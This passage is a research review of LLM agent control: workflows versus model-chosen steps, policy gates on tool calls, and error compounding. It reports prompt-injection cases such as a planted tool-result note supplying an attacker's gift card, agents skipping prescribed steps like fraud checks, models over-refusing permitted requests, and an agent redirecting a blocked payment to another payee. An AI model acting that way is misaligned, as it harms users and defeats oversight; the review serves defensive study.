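Business analysts often draw procedures as diagrams in a standard notation called BPMN, with boxes for tasks and diamonds for branches. In *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia compared three ways to turn such diagrams into agents: their own specialised generator and the general coding assistants Roo and Cline. In all three, the finished agent receives the procedure as instructions, and the model chooses each tool call as the agent runs.

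They tested 300 agents on ten procedures, and about 30,500 runs covered every path through each diagram. The procedures ranged from a weather report with 9 elements to an online order with 52. Each run had exactly one correct sequence of tools.

| Agent built by | Runs with exactly the prescribed calls | Errors per run | Missed calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised generator | 57.69% | 1.27 | 0.86 |
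| Cline | 48.62% | 3.19 | 2.05 |
| Roo | 38.11% | 3.22 | 1.76 |

Most errors were missed calls. Borman and colleagues suggest that the agents built by the general assistants tended to answer as soon as they had enough information instead of finishing the prescribed sequence. Qi and colleagues' example of a model that stops before the eighth page predicts this kind of error. Skipping a lookup that would have changed nothing may do no harm, but if the agent skips a fraud check, the procedure has failed even if the customer receives the right answer.

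Borman and colleagues did not test a fixed program, so their experiment does not compare code with a model. They accept that a fixed graph could run these procedures. A correct program would have called exactly the prescribed tools every time. They chose model control because real customers correct themselves and change their minds, and because staff who don't program can edit instructions written in ordinary language. They also told Roo and Cline not to hardcode the implementation. Their evaluation used GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and current models would probably skip fewer steps.

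Tests of final results can miss such errors. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined the full records of coding agents on 200 tasks in bug fixing, terminal work and Android app development. It covered 11 kinds of defect in how the agents worked, including steps whose results the agent never used, repeated steps that changed nothing, and runs that kept growing without progress.

They report a rate of "fragile success" for each of 11 combinations of agent and model. They do not define the term exactly, but it apparently means runs that reached a good result by a defective process. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 20.2% for the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen3 Coder Plus. It varied with both the model and the harness. Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with the older Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code raised the rate to 15.4%. GPT-5.4 had a rate of 11.7%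 in OpenAI's Codex and 14.6% in OpenCode.

The software from He and colleagues detected repeated steps well but was much less reliable on defects in the overall structure of a workflow. The human reviewers also agreed less about those defects. All the agents chose their own steps, so the rates do not show whether fixed code would do better. They do show that a success rate like Lwin and Kumar's can hide a poor process. In the COBOL task, a poor process mainly wastes money, because the tests examine the finished program. In a task where a step such as an approval matters for its own sake, a good final result doesn't show that the agent took that step.

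### Fixed stages can also make answers worse

A guarantee that a step runs is useful only if the step helps. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven workflows on ten benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, reading, coding and following instructions. One workflow uses a single agent, and the other six use several. In most of those six, code arranges the stages in advance, such as a debate followed by a final answer. All seven used GPT-4.1 and the same scoring, and ran each of 3,302 tasks three times.

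The single agent got 76.65% of the answers right. Only one of the other six workflows did better. It scored 79.70% after improving the agents' prompts by evolutionary search. The other five scored between 67.89% and 74.94%.

The averages combine very different results on different tasks. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, raised accuracy on following precise instructions from 63.08% to 85.33%, but lowered it on competition mathematics from 48.89% to 4.44%. Overall, it used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final one in 371 tasks from one ChatEval run on school mathematics. The later stages corrected 6 wrong answers and changed 36 right answers to wrong ones.

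This study compares whole designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who orders the steps. The designs also differ in the number of model calls, the prompts and how agents combine answers, and a model may still choose its own tools within a stage. Most of the benchmarks use short, self-contained problems that have little need for a long sequence of steps. Still, the results suggest that running every prescribed stage can reduce accuracy when the stages are badly chosen.

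### Workflows that a model writes in advance

A person wrote the fixed workflows in the COBOL and travel experiments, but in *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) a model writes them. The paper uses 650 company procedures that involve services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. Each procedure has several sets of inputs, 3,220 in total, which lead through different branches, loops and errors. In the first arrangement, the model writes a complete program before it receives any actual input, and code then runs that program without calling the model again. In the second, the model receives the input and chooses one tool call at a time. Both arrangements use the same tools, simulated services and scoring.

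Choosing step by step was more accurate than writing the workflow in advance for every model tested, even though half of the score measures how closely a run matches a reference workflow, which might seem to favour a workflow written in advance. The other half measures whether the run made the right changes and no others. Choosing step by step also took an average of 23.2 times as many model calls and 3.64 times as many generated tokens for the three models compared on these measures.

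The two arrangements give the model different information. The model that writes the workflow has not seen the input or any tool result, so Liu and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to the chance to react during the run. That model also does not get to test the workflow, whereas a human programmer would normally run a new program and fix the bugs.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version of this. When the model could revise its workflow after seeing a record of how it ran, accuracy rose by an average of 6.18 percentage points, and by 6.13 points on inputs not used in the revision. Letting the model build the workflow piece by piece, with software that rejected invalid pieces, added 9.98 points on average without test runs. Training models on 3,000 other workflows added 12.18 points.

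This result is compatible with the COBOL study. Lwin and Kumar's pipeline needed only one general sequence, which experts had worked out beforehand, whereas Liu and colleagues' models had to foresee the branches of hundreds of different procedures. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar loss when agents had to commit to a plan before reading any data. Code keeps a run to the intended steps, but the result can only be as good as those steps.

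### Whether the gap shrinks with stronger models

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step control outscored code that a model wrote in advance by 40.67 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15.12 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.53 with Claude Opus 5. Both arrangements improved through the models of 2024 and 2025, but the gap did not close consistently, and larger models in the same family did not reliably have smaller gaps. If the recent trend continues, code written in advance may soon match step-by-step control on routine procedures, with far fewer model calls.

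This trend concerns workflows that models write, but the evidence conflicts on whether stronger models need less help from workflows that people design. *SA-Bench* (2026) tested models on reproducing research papers as working code. PaperCoder, a system that divides the work into stages, helped less as the models got stronger. It made DeepSeek's results slightly worse. All the scores were low, and the best combination reached 0.301 out of 1.

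In Qiu and colleagues' travel task, the lead over the best competing system was 18.54 points with GPT-5.2, 17.56 with Claude Sonnet 4 and only 5.00 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They give no ATLAS result for GPT-5.2, so the best competitor was not the same for all three models. The lead over a plain agent loop was between 20 and 25 points for all three, with no sign of a decline.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before the experiment that the most capable models would depend less on the arrangement they ran in, but the results did not support this. GAIA is a set of questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in a plain agent loop, a system that writes a plan and then carries it out, and a system with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. On the harder questions, after Starace excluded runs affected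 by a software fault, the choice of arrangement changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 points, more than for any other model. Both structured arrangements beat the plain loop. The choice of arrangement changed GPT-5.5's accuracy by only about 6 points.

The comparison is seriously flawed because the plain loop had a web browser, while the other two arrangements had a search tool and a text editor, so part of the difference may come from the tools. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning. Leaving it on might have helped the plain loop by letting the model plan before it acted.

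There is no reason to expect one general trend as models improve, because a stronger model is better at running a loop, writing one, and using a good plan. Which arrangement gains more will depend on whether the remaining errors come from skipped steps, which code prevents, or from situations the workflow's author did not foresee.

### Open-ended tasks

Advocates of fixed workflows generally accept that the model should control open-ended work, but there is little direct evidence for this. The largest advantage for model control comes from an extra test by Fu and colleagues on GAIA. They connected GPT-4.1 to Claude Code, which let the model create helper agents, give them work and check their answers during the run. This setup answered 66.67% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.67% for the best of the seven workflows and 37.58% for the single agent. It got 18 of the 26 hardest questions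 right, while none of the others got more than 7.

Fu and colleagues caution against attributing this to runtime control. The seven workflows limited the number of steps in each agent's loop, and Claude Code ran under different limits that the researchers could not match. Claude Code also had different tools, and its prompt already divided the work among a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer. The single agent also chose its own steps but did much worse, so freedom to choose was not enough by itself.

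Starace's results on the same benchmark suggest that some fixed structure can help even with open-ended questions. In the plan-first arrangement, code fixes only the two phases. The model still writes the plan and chooses every tool call that follows, so it can react to what it finds. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this arrangement was the most accurate on the harder questions and also the cheapest.

Qiu and colleagues tested their fixed workflows in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory whose tasks require more discovery than the others they used. In a single run, the workflow solved 17 of 30 tasks and a plain loop solved 13. Both failed on several kinds of task, such as growing plants and working out how traits are inherited, which required discoveries that could not be written into a fixed procedure in advance. On household tasks, which follow a few standard patterns, the workflow solved 97.0% and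 the plain loop 91.0%.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a similar limit on what code can supply. Strong models wrote programs to guide a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, on four benchmarks. The smaller model's average accuracy rose from 0.488 to 0.763, and all 57 runs beat the model on its own. The baseline was a single direct call, not an agent loop, so the comparison measures the value of adding a program but doesn't test whether code or the model should order the steps. The programs still did worse than ones designed with human insight, mainly on tasks whose reasoning was hard to turn into fixed steps.

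## Experiments on gates that admit or refuse tool calls

A gate lets the model choose the order of steps and refuses only the calls that break a rule. Theory predicts that no call that breaks the gate's rules will run if every call passes through the gate and the gate's record is accurate. It does not predict whether someone can turn a company's written policy into rules that code can test, whether an agent will find another way after a refusal, or how much legitimate work the rules will block.

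### Four ways to write a rule

In *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement. In one rule, the trigger is a bank transfer, the predicate is true if the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. If a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob, the software checks the recipient just before the transfer runs. The transfer goes ahead if Bob is the user's son, but the user has to approve it first if Bob is a new colleague. Other enforcements stop the run or make the model reconsider. An enforcement can also carry out an action that the rule's author chose, which a supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's theory could not do.

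*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a gate that also records which earlier events may have influenced each new one. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language from database research in which a definition can refer to itself. With the names changed, the rule against leaks looks like this.

```
deny(A)      :- sends_outside(A), untrusted(A), secret(A).
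untrusted(E) :- stranger_wrote(E).
untrusted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), untrusted(F).
```

The first line denies an action that sends something outside the company and depends on both untrusted and secret material. The other two lines label an event untrusted if a stranger wrote it or if it depends on an untrusted event. Two similar lines define "secret". In the paper's example, an agent reads a supplier's document with a hidden instruction, reads an internal file, and then proposes an email to an outside address. FORGE assumes that each output of the model depends on everything in the model's context, so the email gets both labels and the gate refuses it. Like the cautious leak rule discussed earlier, the gate would also refuse a harmless email proposed in the same context.

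In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "next" and "until". Each of their contracts pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. One guarantee forbids refunds before an approval and refunds above $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after the approval, their gate, ContrAgent, refuses the call because the amount is too high and nothing that happens later could repair the violation.

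ContrAgent refuses a call only if the call would permanently violate a rule, so it never refuses one under a rule like Ray's, which requires a confirmation after every payment. Instead, it reminds the agent of any missing confirmation at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send it.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write their rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Their gate admits a call if at least one permission covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no test fails for lack of data. They proved that the checker admits a call exactly when the policy's logical meaning allows it, but they did not prove that the policy is the right one.

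In the LeanGuard example, a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item and owes the price difference. An attacker plants a note in a tool result, falsely claiming that the customer has already approved the exchange and supplying the attacker's gift card to pay for it. The agent proposes the exchange with that card. LeanGuard checks the shop's database and its own record of the run, and ignores the note because text in a tool result never counts as approval. The proposal fails two requirements because the customer has not confirmed this exchange and the card is not on the account. The agent receives the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer. After the customer confirms on a trusted screen, the agent proposes the exchange again and LeanGuard admits it.

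The confirmation covers only this exchange and can be used only once, like the approvals in Gu and Zhu's net. LeanGuard also records the call before the tool runs, so an agent that gets no response cannot simply submit it again. In the experiments, a separate model simulated the trusted screen, and its mistakes could produce confirmations that no customer had given.

### Violations and task success

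The researchers tested these gates on very different tasks. SOPBench contains requests from seven fields, such as banking and hotels, and the written procedure forbids some of these requests. DTap is a collection of prompt-injection attacks. In Palumbo and colleagues' drug-safety tasks, several agents search a government database, and each needs approval before querying it. The table also includes NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' system for translating company policies into gate rules.

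| Gate, tasks and models | What counts as a violation | Without gate | With gate | Task success without gate | Task success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot, model not stated | Hazardous task carried out | 0–79%, by type of hazard | 0% | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| FORGE, drug safety, GPT-4.1 | Query without approval | 40 in 15 runs | 0 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| FORGE, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Successful attack | 14.1% | 0.9% | 83.7% | 62.5% |
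| ContrAgent, SOPBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Forbidden request not blocked | 68% | 2% | 91% | 90% |
| LeanGuard, τ²-bench, five Qwen models | Forbidden call that changed something | At least 33 | 0 | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, DTap, the same models | Successful direct attack | 57.9% | 5.9% | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| NOMOS, τ²-bench airline, Gemma 4 26B | State-changing call against policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
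| NOMOS, τ²-bench retail, the same model | State-changing call against policy | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

LeanGuard's result of zero violations on τ²-bench is true almost by definition, because the count uses the same rules the gate enforced. The result confirms that the software works as designed. The NOMOS figures are more informative because Yu and colleagues counted violations with separate rules they had written by hand.

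The number of refusals is a poor measure of the harm a gate prevents. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in two sets of runs, whereas the same agents without a gate made only 33 forbidden calls that demonstrably changed something. Many of the stopped calls were malformed or were for tools that belonged to the customer.

A gate can raise task success when violations would have made the task fail anyway. On τ²-bench, for example, a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run fails. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on this benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained most on the airline tasks, where the share it solved in all four attempts rose from 34% to 62%. For Gemini, this share fell from 76% to 68%. The gains came mainly from tasks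 in which the gate had refused a tool call.

But success can also rise because an agent stops acting. When Yu and colleagues ran the airline tasks with the older model Llama 3.3 70B, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8% with the gate, while state-changing calls in 250 runs fell from 413 to 28. With the gate, 117 runs passed, and at least 89 of those changed nothing, so the correct outcome in those runs must have been to leave the database unchanged. A benchmark with many such tasks makes a strict gate look more effective than it is.

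In LeanGuard's DTap experiment, Sankar and colleagues gave the gate no permissions for actions that change anything, which is close to the trivial supervisor that disables every controllable event. Most attacks failed, but so did most of the legitimate work. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while that of legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

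A gate's rules affect legitimate task completion more than its presence does. Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on the same gate and AgentDojo tasks. The first refuses any consequential call once untrusted text has entered the context. The second checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. Attack success was 0.6% under the first policy and 0.9% under the second. The agent completed 83.7% of legitimate tasks with neither policy, 33.2% under the first, and 62.5% under the second.

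### When a model applies the rules

On SOPBench, Xiao and colleagues also tested two arrangements without a code gate: one where the agent had the written procedure in its prompt, and one where a second model judged each call against the procedure. The results depended heavily on how many rules applied to a task.

| Who applies the rules | Permitted tasks completed, 1–2 rules | Permitted tasks completed, 10 or more rules | Forbidden tasks blocked, 1–2 rules | Forbidden tasks blocked, 10 or more rules |
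|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| The agent, from its prompt | 87% | 18% | 100% | 84% |
| A second model | 68% | 6% | 100% | 96% |
| ContrAgent | 78% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With many rules, the models mostly erred by refusing requests that the procedure allowed. Ray's trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked actions predicts that an uncertain judge will wrongly block some actions, but not that it would block so many. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the agent that relied on its prompt blocked 45% of forbidden tasks on average, down from 94%. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, although it completed fewer permitted tasks because the agent itself was less able.

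These models date from 2025, and current ones can probably apply longer procedures. ContrAgent also had the advantage that SOPBench supplies its procedures as explicit trees of conditions, which are easy to convert into contracts. Few companies could provide procedures in this form.

### What agents do after a refusal

Gu and Zhu's estimates of a gate's overhead depended on whether the model repeats a refused call. Sankar and colleagues measured how often models do this on τ²-bench, comparing bare denials with denials that named the failed rule and gave a hint. With bare denials, the gate, LeanGuard, blocked 983 calls for 620 distinct actions, so about 37% of the blocked calls repeated an action it had already refused. With explanations, it blocked 719 calls for 526 distinct actions, and the share of repeats fell to 27%. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, tried each refused action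 1.8 times on average with bare denials and 1.3 times with explanations.

These agents neither gave up a refused call at once nor repeated it forever. After either kind of denial, they changed their next proposal more often than not, so the extreme cases of the replanning loop seem unlikely for ordinary mistakes. A hijacked model might still behave differently, because the injected instruction stays in its context.

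Agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action in 5.5% of cases after a denial without an explanation and 9.1% after a denial with one. These rates are low partly because many refused actions were not permitted in any form, such as cancelling a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

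Explanations made a much larger difference in an experiment by Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*. When a call violates a constraint, their gate returns that constraint, an explanation, and the records that could supply valid arguments. It then requires a corrected call that states where each value comes from, and checks the new call before running it. They compared three responses to a violation, using the model Qwen3 235B on AgentDyn, a harder successor to AgentDojo.

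| Response to a violation | Change in task success, compared with no gate |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2 points |
| Report a violation without details | −10.5 points |
| Return the constraint and require a corrected call | +6.5 points |

All three responses reduced successful attacks to about zero, so the explanation affected only whether the agent finished its work. Stopping the run left many tasks unfinished because most runs broke at least one rule.

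Part of the 17-point gap between the two kinds of retry may come from reminding the agent of its task. Summers and colleagues had a model write separate rules for each task, with messages such as "Buy shirt from order history", which repeats part of the user's request. Palumbo and colleagues found on AgentDojo that repeating the request after each batch of tool results, without a gate, raised success under attack from 56.9% to 72.5%. LeanGuard's hints came from general shop policies, so they could not repeat the user's request.

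Agents recover most easily when the refusal points to a single missing step. In Palumbo and colleagues' drug-safety tasks, the gate refused 40 queries that lacked approval. The agents then requested approval, tried again, and still reached the correct answer in all 15 runs. The extra calls raised the average time per run from 59 to 67 seconds and the cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

But an agent may not try again even after a clear message. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, success fell from 90% to 83% under ContrAgent because the agent did not try again after receiving the message, although it was free to and could still have completed the task.

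The harness could also propose the correction. Sankar and colleagues replayed their recorded denials and had Lean search for a similar call that the policy would admit. The search found a provably permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. They have not yet tried giving the corrections to a running agent. A permitted call may not be what the user wanted, so someone still has to decide which changes preserve the user's intent.

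### Rules that block legitimate work

Some of the rules that Yu and colleagues extracted would have made a task impossible to finish. Of the 53 candidate rules for the retail policy, 4 blocked the tool needed to satisfy them. The authentication rule, for example, blocked the tools for authenticating a customer. In terms of the theory, the gate would have been safe but not nonblocking. The problem persisted when they used a larger, frontier model to extract the airline rules. It produced an authentication rule, but the airline system had no authentication tool, so the rule would have refused every call.

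Their software removes such defects one rule at a time. They built a file of two rules, each of which blocked the tool needed to satisfy the other, and the file passed every check. The earlier rules on refunds and emails conflict in the same way.

Xiao and colleagues check their contracts together by testing whether any run could satisfy all of them. This test is weaker than nonblocking. A set of contracts can pass because one run satisfies it, even if an agent that takes a different permitted first step gets stuck.

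Other faulty rules let the agent continue but block the work it was meant to do. A telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The extracted rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded runs that had succeeded without a gate, where this rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. The same condition, applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, refused none of 44 calls.

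Replay needs no new model calls, but it cannot show what an agent would have done after the refusal. A call that the gate refuses in a successful run may also have broken the policy without affecting the score.

Wang and colleagues, who designed AgentSpec, had OpenAI's o1 write rules from short safety guidelines. A guideline about pouring liquids safely became a ban on all pouring, so a household robot could no longer water a plant. Their hand-written rules for a coding agent also stopped harmless programs. The rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers, inspecting them in the role of the user, let 58 run because those programs could do no damage. Such errors do less harm when the gate asks the user for approval instead of refusing outright, provided that the user reads the request.

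A rule may also be correct but not worth enforcing literally. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded τ²-bench runs against their contracts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it solved no task all four times without breaking a rule. Most of this drop came from a single rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the model broke in at least 97% of its successful runs. A gate that enforced this rule would have interrupted almost every successful run to prevent something that rarely mattered to the customer.

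Sometimes the gate lacks the information to separate legitimate work from an attack. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, but it also reduced success on legitimate tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%. It allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before, so it refuses to pay a bill if the account number appears only in the bill. CaMeL has the same difficulty with data from untrusted sources. On the Slack tasks, one rule change stopped all the remaining attacks but reduced success on legitimate tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

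*TACT-BENCH* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) penalises such refusals. A simulated customer tries to talk a shop's agent into a forbidden action and, in some tasks, later asks for a permitted alternative. The agent fails if it takes the forbidden action or does not complete the alternative. The second condition tests something close to nonblocking, since a legitimate way to finish still exists after the attack. Across six models, two runtime defences lowered the failure rate by only about 8% to 9% on average. They also did not consistently improve a score that gives credit for refusals only in proportion to success on matching legitimate tasks.

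### Rules that nobody wrote

In all of these experiments, someone had decided what counted as a failure before the agents ran. The benchmarks can therefore test how well a gate enforces known rules, but they are poorly suited to finding hazards that nobody thought to forbid. A company that installs a gate usually has no independent list of failures to check its rules against.

Yu and colleagues' measurements show how easily a rule can be overlooked. Using hand-written checking rules, they first measured a violation rate of 3.3% for retail calls under the gate. They then had another model review a sample of 160 airline and retail calls, and checked the disagreements against the records. The checking rules had missed a refund to the wrong card and two exchanges of an item for itself. After they added two rules for these cases, the measured rate rose to 6.9%. The gate had no rule against either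 kind of violation, and the two kinds made up 21 of the 40 violations it had let through.

Missing rules also limited ContrAgent. Xiao and colleagues replayed its SOPBench contracts over 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models, and the contracts caught about 75%. The rate rose only to 75.4% when the monitor had perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts. The contracts caught 55% of the recorded unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is hard to reconcile with the live test of the same model, where ContrAgent blocked 98% of forbidden tasks. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs.

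Sankar and colleagues looked for gaps by having their largest Qwen model judge each τ²-bench run against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without a gate and 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and explanations, even though every call in the LeanGuard runs had satisfied the Lean rules. They reviewed the flagged runs and found errors by the judge, but also requirements missing from the Lean policy.

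Some harms involve no tool call. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that did harm through the agent's written reply succeeded in 41.0% of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. A gate on tool calls cannot stop an agent from giving a patient dangerous advice unless the reply must also pass through a gate that can judge its content.

An action can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, NOMOS blocked a payment to the attacker, and the agent then sent the money to somebody the customer had paid before, which the customer had not asked for. The policy allowed the second payment, and the benchmark did not count it as a successful attack because the attacker received nothing.

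## Experiments on models that work from their own earlier output

Before each new output, a model reads its earlier output, including any refused calls, wrong sums, failed searches and mistaken notes. The compounding formula assumes that steps fail independently. Earlier output could make that assumption false, because a correct step can build on a wrong number, an error can make new errors more likely, and the model can repair an error it sees.

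### Errors planted in a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from errors in carrying out the task. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

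The researchers first tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that answered without thinking first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce this result, so the rate must have risen during the run. It rose even when a turn was counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was correct.

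A model's accuracy could fall over many turns because its context grows or because the context contains its own errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone reduces it. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because models learn to produce likely continuations, and a history full of wrong answers makes another one likely.

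They then tested several possible remedies:

- **Size.** Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.
- **Thinking.** Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Merely prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.
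- **Self-checking.** Instructions to recheck the total every turn helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks filled the context and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.
- **A shortened history.** Accuracy improved as the researchers kept fewer past turns in the context. This works here because the latest total is all the model needs, but an agent may need an approval from forty turns ago.

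This experiment is direct evidence that steps are not independent, because the researchers changed only the errors in the history and the later error rate changed. But it weakens the compounding formula less than it may seem, because the formula counts a run as failed after its first error. Self-conditioning affects how much goes wrong after that error and how likely the agent is to recover.

In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of steps that followed an error. The paper similarly notes that only error rates after a correct history enter its bound on flawless runs. The two rates are also weaker evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, since a hard stretch of a problem would produce errors in a row anyway. Some errors do look independent. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that some models' mistakes in long additions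 fit a formula in which each difficult carry fails independently with the same probability.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Reading these records cannot establish that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

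### Duplicates, sums and a counter

Keeping a running total requires several abilities, and Serval (2026) scored three of them separately in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to write a counter that goes up by one, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared earlier, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's own answers stayed in its context.

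Only the model's ability to detect duplicates declined during the runs. In 20 runs, the counter was right in all 8,000 steps, and errors in the code or the sum stayed at roughly 0.4% per step. The chance of a first mistake about duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. The model missed repeats of codes from much earlier in the run and increasingly reported new codes as repeats.

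Serval then added a block of text before every record, as a memory system might. The table gives results from a second machine.

| Text added before each record | Runs with a counter error | First duplicate error, chance per step | Steps with a wrong code or sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.39% | 0.77% |
| The rules again | 6 of 8 | 14% | 0.69% |
| Codes seen so far | 20 of 20 | 0.19% | 0.57% |
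| Irrelevant text | 20 of 20 | 0.48% | 0.58% |

The list of codes reduced duplicates, as intended, but broke the counter in every run, so a developer who measured only duplicates would have considered the list an improvement.

In another test, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs when nothing else was added, in 19 when neutral words were added, and in none when the exact count was added. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those later lost count again.

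These results change the earlier account in two ways. First, an error rate can rise without self-conditioning. When Serval counted only steps with an entirely correct history, the rate of duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The numbers are small, but they suggest that later steps were harder. This contradicts the assumption that the error rate is constant, not the assumption that errors are independent. Second, one error can spoil the rest of a run without causing new mistakes. If a model correctly adds one to a wrong counter, the count stays wrong, but Sinha and colleagues' measure would score the step as correct.

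Models also inherit their earlier errors on harder tasks. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) analyses a 64-step calculation in which the model used a wrong or missing value 19 times and inherited an earlier error 26 times, but made no separate arithmetic mistakes. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), models computed a standard digital fingerprint through a long chain of dependent tool calls, and each failed run traced back to a single original error.

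Serval's reminder came from the experimenter, who knew the right answer. For a counter, ordinary code can supply the right answer, as the "for" loop in the eight-page example does. An accurate reminder may not be enough when the model has to work out what the stored facts imply. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an accurate table of the current state reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of rule violations from 49% to 32%, while the model's own reasoning about that state reduced it to 6%.

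Serval tested one synthetic task, mostly on one small model without thinking enabled. Current frontier models think by default and may well keep count throughout.

### Failed actions and false records

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether failed actions in an agent's history make it less likely to complete tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of it. Hard tasks alone would produce such a pattern, so the researchers also paused runs partway and inserted failed actions without changing the simulated house or the number of steps remaining. One insertion lowered success by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, so the failures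 themselves account for only 1.9 to 3.8 points.

Past failures therefore do have an effect, but it is much smaller than in the raw comparison. In Gu and Zhu's replanning loop, a refusal uses up one call and leaves the model unchanged. If a refused call acts like the failed actions in this experiment, each refusal also makes the agent slightly less likely to finish.

Deleting failures from the history raised success in Wang and colleagues' test, but those failures had left no trace outside the context. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over after an agent had already saved a wrong value. Adding a truthful note that gave the right value raised the share of the next few entries that ended up correct from 51% to 66%. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the right value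 all along lowered that share from 50% to 44%.

They also tested false receipts in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. After an agent wrote to a database, they chose whether the write took effect and, independently, what the receipt reported.

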